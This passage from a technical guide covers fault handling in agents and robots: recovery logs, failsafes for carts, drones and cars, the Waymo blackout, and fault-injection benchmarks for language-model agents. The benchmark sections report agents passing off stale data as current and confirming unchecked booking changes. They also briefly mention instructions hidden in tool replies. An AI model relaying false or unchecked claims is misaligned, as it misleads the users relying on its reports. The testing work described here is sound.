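5. Compare these with every unconfirmed entry in the intention log, and mark each one as done, not done or unknown.
6. Correct any notes that the observations contradict, such as the one that still lists cart 7 as broken down.
7. Save the new state, then allow actions again, except those that depend on an unknown outcome.

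Suppose the harness finds three unconfirmed entries in the log:

| Entry in the log | What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cart 3 to load two pallets at bay 14 | The order list shows the order as finished, and the camera shows two pallets on the cart | Marks the entry as done |
| Cart 5 to go to the dock | The order is not on the list, and cart 5 is still parked | Sends the order again with the same key |
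| Book a lorry from an outside company | The company accepts no keys and has no list of bookings to check | Marks the outcome as unknown and asks the operator to phone the company |

If the intention log is also gone, the harness has to check the customers' original orders, or ask the operator, to determine whose pallets cart 3 is carrying. Until it has done so, the two pallets should stay where they are.

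## Robots and vehicles that lose sensing or their link

The warehouse agent can leave two pallets where they are until somebody finds out whose they are, and when a software agent returns an error, its files and databases stay as they were. But a cart that loses its position at 1.5 metres a second keeps moving while its software works out what to do. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second before it brakes, and then needs another 55 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

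A moving machine needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. It must be able to reach that state using only the interfaces that still work.

### Stopping or carrying on

A warehouse cart is usually in a safe state when it is standing still. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes straight into a safe state when something fails. The mechanism can be simple, such as a spring that closes the brake whenever the power fails.

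A drone can't switch itself off in the air because it would fall. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure, at least until it has landed. After a failure in a car park, a car can brake to a stop and stay there, but on a motorway it has to keep steering until it reaches the hard shoulder.

A vehicle that must keep moving after a fault needs more backup equipment than one that can stop. A cart needs one reliable brake, while a car that must steer for another ten seconds needs a second source of power, steering and sensing that the first fault has not affected. Shutting down after a fault can be disastrous in a system that has to keep running. Ariane 5's inertial units shut down as a fail-safe response, although a rocket has no safe state in flight.

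A state may also be safe only for a while, or only in some places. A hovering drone is safe until its battery runs out, so hovering only delays the problem. A parked cart is safe unless it is blocking a fire exit.

### How long a machine can rely on old state

A cart that loses the position service can still estimate where it is from its last known position, its speed and its heading. This method, called dead reckoning, gets worse as the cart moves. Suppose cart 7 drives at 1.5 metres a second, its speed reading is wrong by 2%, and its heading is wrong by one degree. Each second adds an error along the aisle and another across it:

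along the aisle: 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.030 m

across the aisle: 1.5 × sin 1° ≈ 0.026 m

combined: √(0.030² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.040 m

If the cart can be 0.4 metres off without hitting anything, it can use dead reckoning from its last known position for about ten seconds, or 15 metres of driving. The agent at the other end of the network has to allow for the cart's whole movement, so its estimate can be 0.4 metres off after only 0.27 seconds. The cart should therefore do the dead reckoning itself.

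Several things shorten the ten seconds:

- **An error at the start.** If the last known position was already off by 0.1 metres, only 0.3 metres of margin remain, which last 7.5 seconds.
- **Braking.** A cart that brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels 1.1 metres before it stops, so it has to start braking after about 9.3 seconds.
- **A growing heading error.** If the heading drifts by a further tenth of a degree every second, the cart uses up the margin in about 8.4 seconds.

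Slowing down gives the position service more time to come back, but it doesn't let the cart travel any farther, because the error depends on the distance covered. At 0.5 metres a second, the cart uses up its 15-metre margin in 30 seconds.

The margin also covers only the cart's own position. Dead reckoning can't show that somebody has stepped into the aisle. A cart that loses its position can use the ten seconds to get clear of a crossing, but one that loses its obstacle sensor should brake immediately.

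### How a drone autopilot responds to each loss

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones and other vehicles. Its documentation, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, lists a planned response, called a failsafe, for each interface the drone may lose:

| What the drone loses | What triggers the failsafe | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Radio controller | No stick commands for a set time | Whatever the owner chose in advance, such as hold, return or land |
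| Data link to the ground station | No connection for a set time | Whatever the owner chose in advance |
| Position | No usable speed or position measurement for a set time or, when hovering, too large an estimated error | Gives a human pilot simpler controls or, with no pilot, tries to return, land or descend |
| Battery charge | Charge below set levels, or too little left to get home | Warns, returns or lands, depending on the level and the owner's settings |

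In most failsafes, the drone first holds its position for a set number of seconds so that the pilot can notice the problem and take over, or the link can recover. This hold starts only after a timeout has detected the loss. During the timeout, the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position, so at 10 metres a second it travels 10 metres without pilot control for each second of timeout. The PX4 documentation therefore recommends keeping the timeout short.

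A builder can order a drone's responses to a lost position so that each needs less information than the one before, which leaves the drone a fallback even when nearly everything has failed. Without a pilot, the drone first tries to fly home, which requires a valid global position and a recorded home position. If it lacks either, it tries to land, which requires only a local position estimate. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends. A fixed-wing drone can't descend on the spot, so it first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case its position comes back.

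When several failsafes trigger at once, the drone takes the most severe action. If the owner chose "return" for a lost radio controller and "land" for a lost ground station, a drone that loses both will land. The rule is predictable, but the most severe action is not always safe. Landing is worse than returning when the drone is over a lake, so the owner has to choose the settings with the site in mind.

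The battery failsafe can take distance from home into account. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes on a full battery and needs three minutes to get home and land. A fixed limit of 10% would send it home with two minutes of flight left, which is too late. PX4 can instead start the return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home and land.

According to PX4's documentation, the failsafe that uses that comparison never triggers if the owner hasn't entered the battery's capacity or the battery doesn't report its remaining time, and the drone gives no sign of this. Only the fixed limits then protect the drone. A failsafe also depends on interfaces, so it needs its own rows in the failure table.

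The pilot can also stop the motors with a kill switch. According to PX4's documentation, a flying vehicle will then start to fall, but the motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. Cutting the power is the natural way to make a cart safe, but for a flying vehicle it is a last resort for protecting people on the ground.

### Robot arms that lose their cameras

A robot arm can usually stop when a camera fails, but it may stop with a drawer half open or a cup in its gripper. Some researchers have tested whether it could finish the job instead. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

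In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran vision-language-action models in 900 simulated kitchen scenes, 50 for each of 18 tasks. Whenever a robot completed a scene with all its cameras, they repeated the scene and permanently cut off some or all of the cameras partway through. They also built a remedy called MINT, which trains the model on examples with missing views and can fill in a missing view with a predicted image while the robot is working.

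The table gives results for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model. The totals are sums of the paper's results for the individual tasks, in which the cameras failed 30% of the way through.

| Cameras | Scenes completed, original model | Scenes completed with MINT |
|---|---|---|
| All working | 405 of 900 (45.0%) | 490 of 900 (54.4%) |
| Both cameras on the robot's base lost | 102 (11.3%) | 276 (30.7%) |
| Wrist camera lost | 84 (9.3%) | 259 (28.8%) |
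| All lost | 23 (2.6%) | 85 (9.4%) |

Losing the single wrist camera did slightly more harm than losing both cameras on the base, probably because only the wrist camera shows the gripper close up. A builder therefore can't tell which camera is critical by counting how many remain. Averaged over the tasks, MINT kept fewer of its successes when the wrist camera failed early (46%) than when it failed 60% of the way through (65%).

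The benefit was smaller for a second model, π0.5, and MINT did not help it when the wrist camera failed early. Jiang and colleagues also ran ten trials per task and condition on a real AgiBot G2 robot, where MINT did better than the original model under every kind of camera loss.

### The danger of acting on predicted images

MINT produces some of its images with a world model, which predicts how a scene will look after the robot's next movements. If the robot loses its base cameras while carrying a cup and the cup slips, the world model may still produce an image with the cup in the gripper, because it works from the commands the robot has sent. The robot then acts on that image as if a camera had taken it. Later predictions start from earlier ones, so a mistake can grow.

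MINT's main safeguard is a check against the camera that still works. The world model also predicts the wrist view, and the software compares this prediction with the real wrist image. If the two differ too much, MINT withdraws the predicted views for the rest of the attempt and marks them as missing. It also withdraws them after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds. In the example, the wrist camera would show an empty gripper but not a person reaching in from the side, outside its field of view.

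When every camera fails, MINT has no real image for comparison, so it extrapolates from the motion between the last two frames and withdraws the result once the robot has moved too far. It starts these checks only after 3.2 seconds, and until then the robot acts on unverified images.

The predictions also contribute little. Jiang and colleagues combined success with working cameras and success after each kind of loss into one score out of 100:

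| Version of GR00T N1.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.6 |
| Extra training without missing views, plus predicted images | 35.1 |
| Extra training with missing views, no predicted images | 43.8 |
| MINT, with both | 46.2 |

Predicted images added only 2.4 points to a model that had already been trained with missing views. They helped most when the base cameras failed early, and made no clear difference when all the cameras failed. Extra training also explains nearly all of MINT's better results with working cameras, since the version trained without missing views reached 53.2%.

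For most builders, the safer part of the method is also the more useful one. During training, the software marks a lost camera as missing and keeps its image slot from influencing the model's actions. This applies the null state to images, so the model can distinguish a lost camera from a dark room.

### Cameras that cut out briefly

A camera link may also drop for a moment and come back. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues tested this in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), using a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zip and folding a towel. Their model plans movements in short batches. In the test, each batch had a 10% chance of losing all three cameras. If a task takes 20 batches, 88% of attempts include at least one batch without camera input (1 − 0.9²⁰).

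An ordinary model tends to rely on vision and neglect its other inputs, in this case the written instruction and the electric currents in the motors. To correct this, the training method estimates which kind of input the model relies on most and removes that input from some of the training examples. It also rewards the model for spreading its attention more evenly.

| Training | All cameras working | Brief losses of all cameras |
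|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout, without the reward for even attention | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Each total combines six tasks with five trials each. The ordinary model's score fell too far for chance to explain. The targeted-dropout model's score did not change, but it is less certain that its performance really stayed the same, because with 30 trials per condition a real change of about 25 percentage points in either direction could go unnoticed. This model succeeded at unplugging a plug five times with the interruptions and three times without them, a difference that is almost certainly luck.

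The method may worsen performance when the cameras work. With working cameras, the ordinary model closed the zip in three of five trials, while the model with targeted dropout never did. It kept failing to grasp the pull tab, which needs precise vision, though Shikada and colleagues say their results do not establish the cause. They did not test a camera that stays off.

Blind batches also caused sudden movements. In the ordinary model, the average change in motor commands was 3.1 times as large when a blind batch arrived as when a normal one did. With targeted dropout, it was 2.3 times as large. For an arm that works near people, a jerk may matter more than a failed task, so the controller should limit how fast commands can change, whatever the model produces.

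### Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout

Driverless cars with working sensors can still stall if they depend on people for some decisions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the first account from the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. The blackout caused so many requests at once that answers came late and some cars waited at the junctions.

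Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless passenger services, gave more detail. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added evidence from the city's emergency services in February.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark traffic signals | Waymo |
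| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | SFMTA |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal | Waymo |
| After 17:14 | A stalled car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
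| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars | SFMTA |

A queue of this kind can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 cars send requests every minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour it holds 300 cars, and the next one will wait 15 minutes, even though the staff are working at full speed and no component has failed.

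Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFMTA puts at up to 64, someone had to retrieve the car. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so not every stop was due to a dark traffic signal.

The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport. These numbers are probably too low, since emergency staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo's account also differs from the city's in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Waymo described the first hours as free of notable problems, but firefighters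 had already encountered a blocked road at 14:20.

### What caused the delays

The overload of remote staff is the best-supported cause, though the evidence for it is Waymo's own account. Waymo has not published the number of requests, the waiting times or the share of the 1,593 stops that the queue caused. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the disruption came from the confirmation rule rather than the general traffic chaos.

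A second possible cause, still conjecture, is that mobile networks may slow down in a blackout, which would delay both the requests and the answers. *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (centro.co.il, 2025) reports that Waymo had been asked about this but had not replied by publication. In its later answer to the commission, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests.

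Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The rule makes a single car safer at a dark junction, but when hundreds of cars need confirmation at once, their requests can overwhelm the staff. A car that got no answer also stayed stopped at the junction, which is a poor place to wait. A better default would be for the car to pull over at the nearest clear kerb after a set time. Waymo did direct its cars to pull over and park that evening, but only after it had suspended the service.

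### Replies and regulation

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that are out, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Both changes address the cause Waymo identified. But the regional marker has to reach the cars over a network, so it may not arrive if an earthquake knocks out the mobile masts as well as the power.

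Waymo also told the commission that the event raised no safety issues for the commission's rules to address. The city disagrees, and SFMTA asks the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with the emergency services, and data on where cars stall and for how long. This data would also help answer the open questions about the cause.

Outside experts also wanted regulators to act. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman calls for proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations, with a backup for catastrophic failures. Such a backup would need its own network link.

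Officials have responded gradually. Both state regulators said they were looking into the incident, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was preparing standards for remote drivers. A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked in July for statewide rules for emergencies and major events, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July.

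In a separate matter, the department ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction zones on Highway 101.

### Robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

In San Francisco, the stalled cars mainly harmed the people they blocked. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the road in an incident reported on 1 April 2026, some of them in fast traffic. A car that stops in fast traffic also endangers its passengers and the people in the vehicles behind it. A driver approaching at 80 kilometres an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 69 metres to stop.

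When so many cars stop in one incident, they probably share a cause, such as a fault in a data centre, a software update or the mobile network. The stop alone does not show which, but the cars' logs could. If the link failed, the logs would contain a gap in the messages while the cameras kept recording. If a software fault stopped the cars, the messages might have continued normally.

Whatever the cause, a car in fast traffic needs a way to reach the side of the road, and it cannot rely on old data to get there. With the cart's one-degree heading error, a car that drives without sensor data for ten seconds at 80 kilometres an hour ends up 3.9 metres to one side of where it should be, more than the width of a typical lane. It has to keep enough working sensors and computing power on board to change lanes safely without outside help. If it has lost its sensors too, braking in its lane with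 the hazard lights on may be the least dangerous option.

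## Testing an agent by injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. A builder can do this in a simulation or on copied data, where a wrong decision does no harm, and can repeat the same fault after every change to the agent. The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan encountered faults on public roads, where nobody could repeat the event under controlled conditions.

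### Setting up a test

Take the warehouse's crashed position service, which kept returning old positions. With simulated carts, a builder could test the agent's response in six steps:

1. Place the injector, a program that can alter messages, between the agent and the position service.
2. Choose the fault and its persistence. Here the injector freezes the position of cart 7, and the fault is permanent, so every later reply contains the same value.
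3. Fire the fault at a known point, such as the first request after cart 7 passes the 12-metre mark.
4. Log each call, the service's real reply and the reply that the agent received.
5. Run the same task again with the injector in place but passing on every message unchanged.
6. Score what the agent noticed, did and reported.

Iannillo and colleagues' MCP injector acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so a builder does not have to modify either. Runs in which the injector changed nothing showed no detectable difference from runs without it, so the injector itself was probably not lowering the scores.

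For a tool that changes something, such as one that places orders, it matters whether the fault occurs before or after the change. The injector can return a timeout without contacting the tool, or it can let the tool place the order and then withhold the reply. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so a test that includes only the first will reward an agent for resending every order that times out.

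Many injectors fire at random, so some runs contain no fault. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, a task with four calls has a 46% chance of containing none (0.825⁴). Choosing the injection point in advance avoids this, but the timing of some faults still depends on what the agent does. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and wrong values typically fired at step 2, but missing tools and renamed parameters typically fired at step 5, because the agent first had to call the affected tool. Comparing these two groups therefore also means comparing early faults with late ones.

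### Scoring four outcomes

A single pass or fail can hide a lot. The agent might deliver every pallet correctly after nearly causing a collision on the way. Four separate scores make such a run visible:

| Outcome | Question | Evidence in the position test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Did the agent treat the reply as a problem? | It marks the position as unknown or requests a camera image |
| Recovery | Did the task end in the right state? | Every pallet is in the right place |
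| Fabrication | Did the agent state something false or unsupported as fact? | It tells the operator that cart 7 has broken down |
| Harm | Did the agent cause damage or danger at any point? | Two carts come within a metre of each other |

Ordinary code can often score an agent's recovery from a fault. For example, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) checks a travel booking by looking up whether the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, regardless of what the agent says.

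Tests should grade harm by severity, because deleting a file is worse than misplacing it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. It leaves the weighted result out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

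### The fault-robustness ratio

To compare agents of different ability, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy with faults by accuracy without them and cap the result at 1:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

If an agent solves 80% of its tasks normally and 60% with faults, the ratio of the two accuracies is 0.75. A weak agent can have a higher ratio than a strong one. An agent that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores only 0.80, although it still solves far more tasks. A report should therefore give both accuracies alongside the ratio.

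The cap also biases the average score slightly downward. Even if faults have no effect on an agent, its accuracy with faults will differ slightly from its accuracy without them by chance. The cap reduces any score above 1 to 1 but leaves scores below 1 unchanged, so the average is a little below 1.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the ratio for 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The injector chose one call in five at random and drew a fault from this mix:

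| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Network error | 15% |
| Partial data | 5% |
| Malformed reply | 3% |
| Empty reply | 2% |

Most models handled the injected faults well, scoring near 1 on the airline tasks and high on GAIA. Rewording the user's request revealed much clearer differences between the models than injecting faults did. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use.

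The agents also met far fewer faults than one call in five suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector makes up to three retries itself before it returns a fault, and these succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which the agent sees a fault is then:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about one call in 48 reaches the agent with a fault, and about one in 2,400 with an empty reply. Partial, malformed and empty replies, which normally carry no error message, together affect about one call in 480. An agent that made ten calls per task and failed every task containing one of these replies would lose only about 2% of its successes and still score 0.98. The high scores are good evidence that agents with automatic retries can cope with brief, explicit errors, but they provide very little evidence about silent failures.

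### How the mix of faults changes the ranking

Wrong content makes up a larger share, 19.1%, of the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues drew from public bug reports. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Agents A and B both complete every task when nothing goes wrong, and each test run contains one fault that reaches the agent. A time limit in the harness turns late and missing replies into explicit errors.

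| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed after an explicit error | 96% | 88% |
| Tasks completed after a silent fault | 30% | 80% |
| Score with 10% silent faults (Rabanser and colleagues) | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Score with 19.1% silent faults (bug reports) | 83.4% | 86.5% |

Agent A does better with the first mix of faults and Agent B with the second, though neither agent has changed. They tie when 13.8% of the faults are silent.

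The persistence of faults can reverse a ranking in the same way. An agent that only retries will do well if faults clear after one call, but badly on the bug-report mix, in which 91% of faults are permanent. Publishing a separate score for each kind of fault and each level of persistence fixes this, because readers can then weight the scores by the faults in their own logs.

### Replaying a recorded run

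If a live tool returns different data on two days, a builder can't tell whether the fault or the data changed the agent's behaviour. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) addresses this by running each task up to three times. The first run uses the real tools and records every reply. The second replays the recorded replies but changes one of them. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. The third run repeats the same fault after the builder has added a possible fix. Because recording involves real calls, Mazumder and Lia recommend using AgentCheck only on read-only or isolated servers.

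Five agents were tested on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Two of the agents used the same Gemini model in different harnesses and got identical totals.

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total passed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
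| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Including attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's reply, raises every agent's total. Llama passed 39 of the 80 scenarios with accidental faults. Every agent did worst on bad data, meaning stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty replies.

In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent population of India. The injector replaced a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The altered result included the year, but three of the five agents still presented the old figure as current. The other two recognised that it was out of date and gave a recent figure.

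Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. Automatic retries had these effects:

| Fault | Passed without a fix (of 10) | Passed with retries (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty reply | 1 | 2 |

Retries fixed every timeout but didn't help with stale data, which stayed at three or four out of ten with every fix tested. A stale reply contains no error, so it doesn't trigger a retry.

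The perfect score on denied permissions is misleading because the injector altered only one call, so the retry reached a working tool. A real denial would usually recur. The experiment shows that retries fix faults that last for one call, and a builder would need to repeat it with permanent faults.

Small changes in these scores may also be due to chance. Llama passed 72 scenarios in the baseline for this experiment, five fewer than in the main comparison. With ten scenarios per fault, a rise from six to seven after a fix does not prove that the fix worked.

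### Faults that never fire

Counting runs in which the injected fault never took effect as faulty runs can understate the fault's impact. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs planned to include them, but missing tools affected only 71% of theirs, because some agents never called the tool that the injector had removed. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never occurred, which left 1,694 of 1,920. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault took effect in 55 of 450 runs. Excluding those runs increases the measured fall in the task completion score from 60% to 67%.

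Excluding runs in which the agent never used the affected tool can bias the comparison, because the remaining runs may involve harder tasks. A fair comparison limits the clean runs to those that reached the same call.

The log also has to include silent faults. ReliabilityBench counts a fault as encountered only if it produces an explicit error, so its count does not show how often an agent received partial data.

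### Clean runs that disagree with each other

An agent's results can vary between runs even without a fault, so Kraishan compared recovery with the 63.3% agreement between clean runs rather than with 100%. That agreement ranged from 84.4% for the standard Claude model to 41.7% for three others, so a builder can't rely on a figure measured on another agent. A builder needs to run each task at least twice without faults before attributing a different result to a fault.

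Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next token, does not remove variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever a model allowed it and ran every task five times, yet many agents solved a task in some runs and failed it in others. Small rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is can change which token a model chooses.

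ReliabilityBench includes this variation in its score by measuring how often an agent succeeds in every one of several runs. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if its runs are independent. The benchmark also varies the fault rate and the wording of the request. Across the main experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording. A test that uses only one wording could therefore overstate how dependable an agent will be with real users.

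### Unreliable model judges

Code can check a final database, but deciding whether an agent noticed a fault requires interpreting what it wrote. Researchers often use a language model as the judge and measure its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kraishan's judge reached a kappa of 0.69 when it labeled only whether the agent had treated a result as a problem. With a third label, for agents that noticed an anomaly but explained it away, kappa fell to 0.47, and Kraishan based no conclusions on the finer labels. The judge in AgentCheck reached between 0.69 and 0.87 against two human readers, depending on the question, but Mazumder and Lia still used fixed rules to determine whether a run passed.

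A judge may also wrongly flag an agent that received false information but did not rely on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated methods could tell when an agent had relied on an injected falsehood. One of the better methods, AgentRx, identified 82% of the runs in which the agent had done so. It also flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had received the falsehood but had not relied on it. The method apparently treated the presence of the falsehood as evidence of reliance.

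Such errors can conceal a real improvement. Suppose a new harness reduces the share of runs that rely on a falsehood from 50% to 20%. With these error rates, the judge would report:

before: 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 53% ≈ 68%

after: 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 53% ≈ 59%

A 30-point improvement would be measured as only nine points. To detect this error, people should label a sample that includes runs in which the agent met the fault and handled it well. Clean runs are too easy a test, since AgentRx wrongly flagged only 8 of 39.

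### Runs in which the truth never appeared

A tester can also blame an agent for ignoring evidence that it never saw. In one SSCBench fault, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. If it tells the customer that the change went through, it may have read the unchanged reservation and disregarded it, or it may never have checked. These two failures call for different remedies.

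He and colleagues ran five agents on this fault and three others, 1,191 runs in all, and the fault fired in all but two. Before testing, they confirmed for every case that an agent could find the truth with its normal tools before it had to use the information. They then recorded when the truth became visible in each run. Of the 141 runs in their main analysis of the booking fault, 101 relied on the false confirmation:

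| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the information | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 runs therefore support the claim that agents ignore contrary evidence. In the other 84, the agents acted without checking, which a harness can prevent by reading the reservation back itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in 30 runs and relied on the confirmation every time. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna saw it before using the information in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation in only one.

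When He and colleagues removed an interface prompt to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the agent did so fell from 61 of 115 to 18. The number in which it relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

The timing also affects what counts as recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the truth appeared late, the agent no longer stood by the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the truth in time, it still stood by the claim at the end. An agent that corrects itself may already have told a customer to go to the airport. He et al. recommend separate scores for preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects.

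### How many runs a test needs

ReliabilityBench illustrates the danger of small samples. In one experiment, Gupta ran agents 80 times with each kind of fault:

| Fault | Successful runs (of 80) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, which are refusals triggered by too many requests, do the most damage. But the results for rate limits and mixed faults differ by two runs, which could easily be luck. A test would need about 1,200 runs of each kind to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

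Larger differences need fewer runs. Suppose a builder wants to tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does, the number of runs for each agent is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 199

Here 0.85 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for those two standards. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 686 runs each. These counts include only runs in which the fault fires, so if it fires 71% of the time, the builder has to plan about 280 runs to get 199.

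Rare failures take even more runs to detect. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so 300 runs without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate with about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even at that rate, a cart that makes thousands of trips a week could fail several times a week.

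These numbers assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If a builder runs 20 tasks ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 54 independent ones:

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

Running 100 tasks twice each would be worth about 154 independent runs for the same number of runs.

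## Reporting a failure to operators, users and authorities

Some faults appear only after an agent is in service, however well the builder tests it. Reports of these faults must go to the model, the operators, the person waiting for the result and sometimes a public authority, with different information for each. In the warehouse example, the crashed position service's cache still returns the positions from 10:00:00, but this time the harness rejects any position more than three seconds old.

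### Error messages for the model

The model requests positions at 10:00:05. The harness sees that the values are five seconds old, tries again at 10:00:06 and 10:00:07, and gets the same measurement time. It orders all moving carts to stop. Cart 7 has reached the 22.5-metre mark by then, and with 1.1 metres of braking it stops about 3.4 metres before the crossing. The harness must now explain this to the model. A poor message would be:

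> Error: position request failed.

This one is better:

> The position service is returning old data from 10:00:00. Two retries returned nothing newer, so further position requests should wait until the harness reports new values. The current positions of all carts that were moving at 10:00:00 are unknown. Parked carts have not moved. The order tool accepted a stop order for every moving cart, but there is no confirmation yet that they stopped. The camera service is working.

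The longer message states what failed, whether a retry can help and what the agent no longer knows. With the short one, the model has to guess all three, so it might repeat the request several times or fall back on the positions from its previous request. Kaynar and colleagues list misreading an error and building on the wrong premise among the failure patterns for their Monitor. A vague message makes this more likely, and a misleading one such as "cart 7 not found" could start a search for a cart that is standing in aisle 4.

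Advice on whether to retry should be based on what the harness has observed. If the harness has tried only once, the message should describe the outcome of another attempt as unknown. The message should also reach the model as a tool result marked as an error, because some MCP clients don't pass on protocol errors. Technical details, such as the line of code that failed, belong in the operators' record because they are more useful to an engineer than to the model.

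### The record for operators

An engineer who investigates the fault the next day needs to reconstruct what the service returned, what the model received and what the agent did about it. For the request at 10:00:05, the record could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
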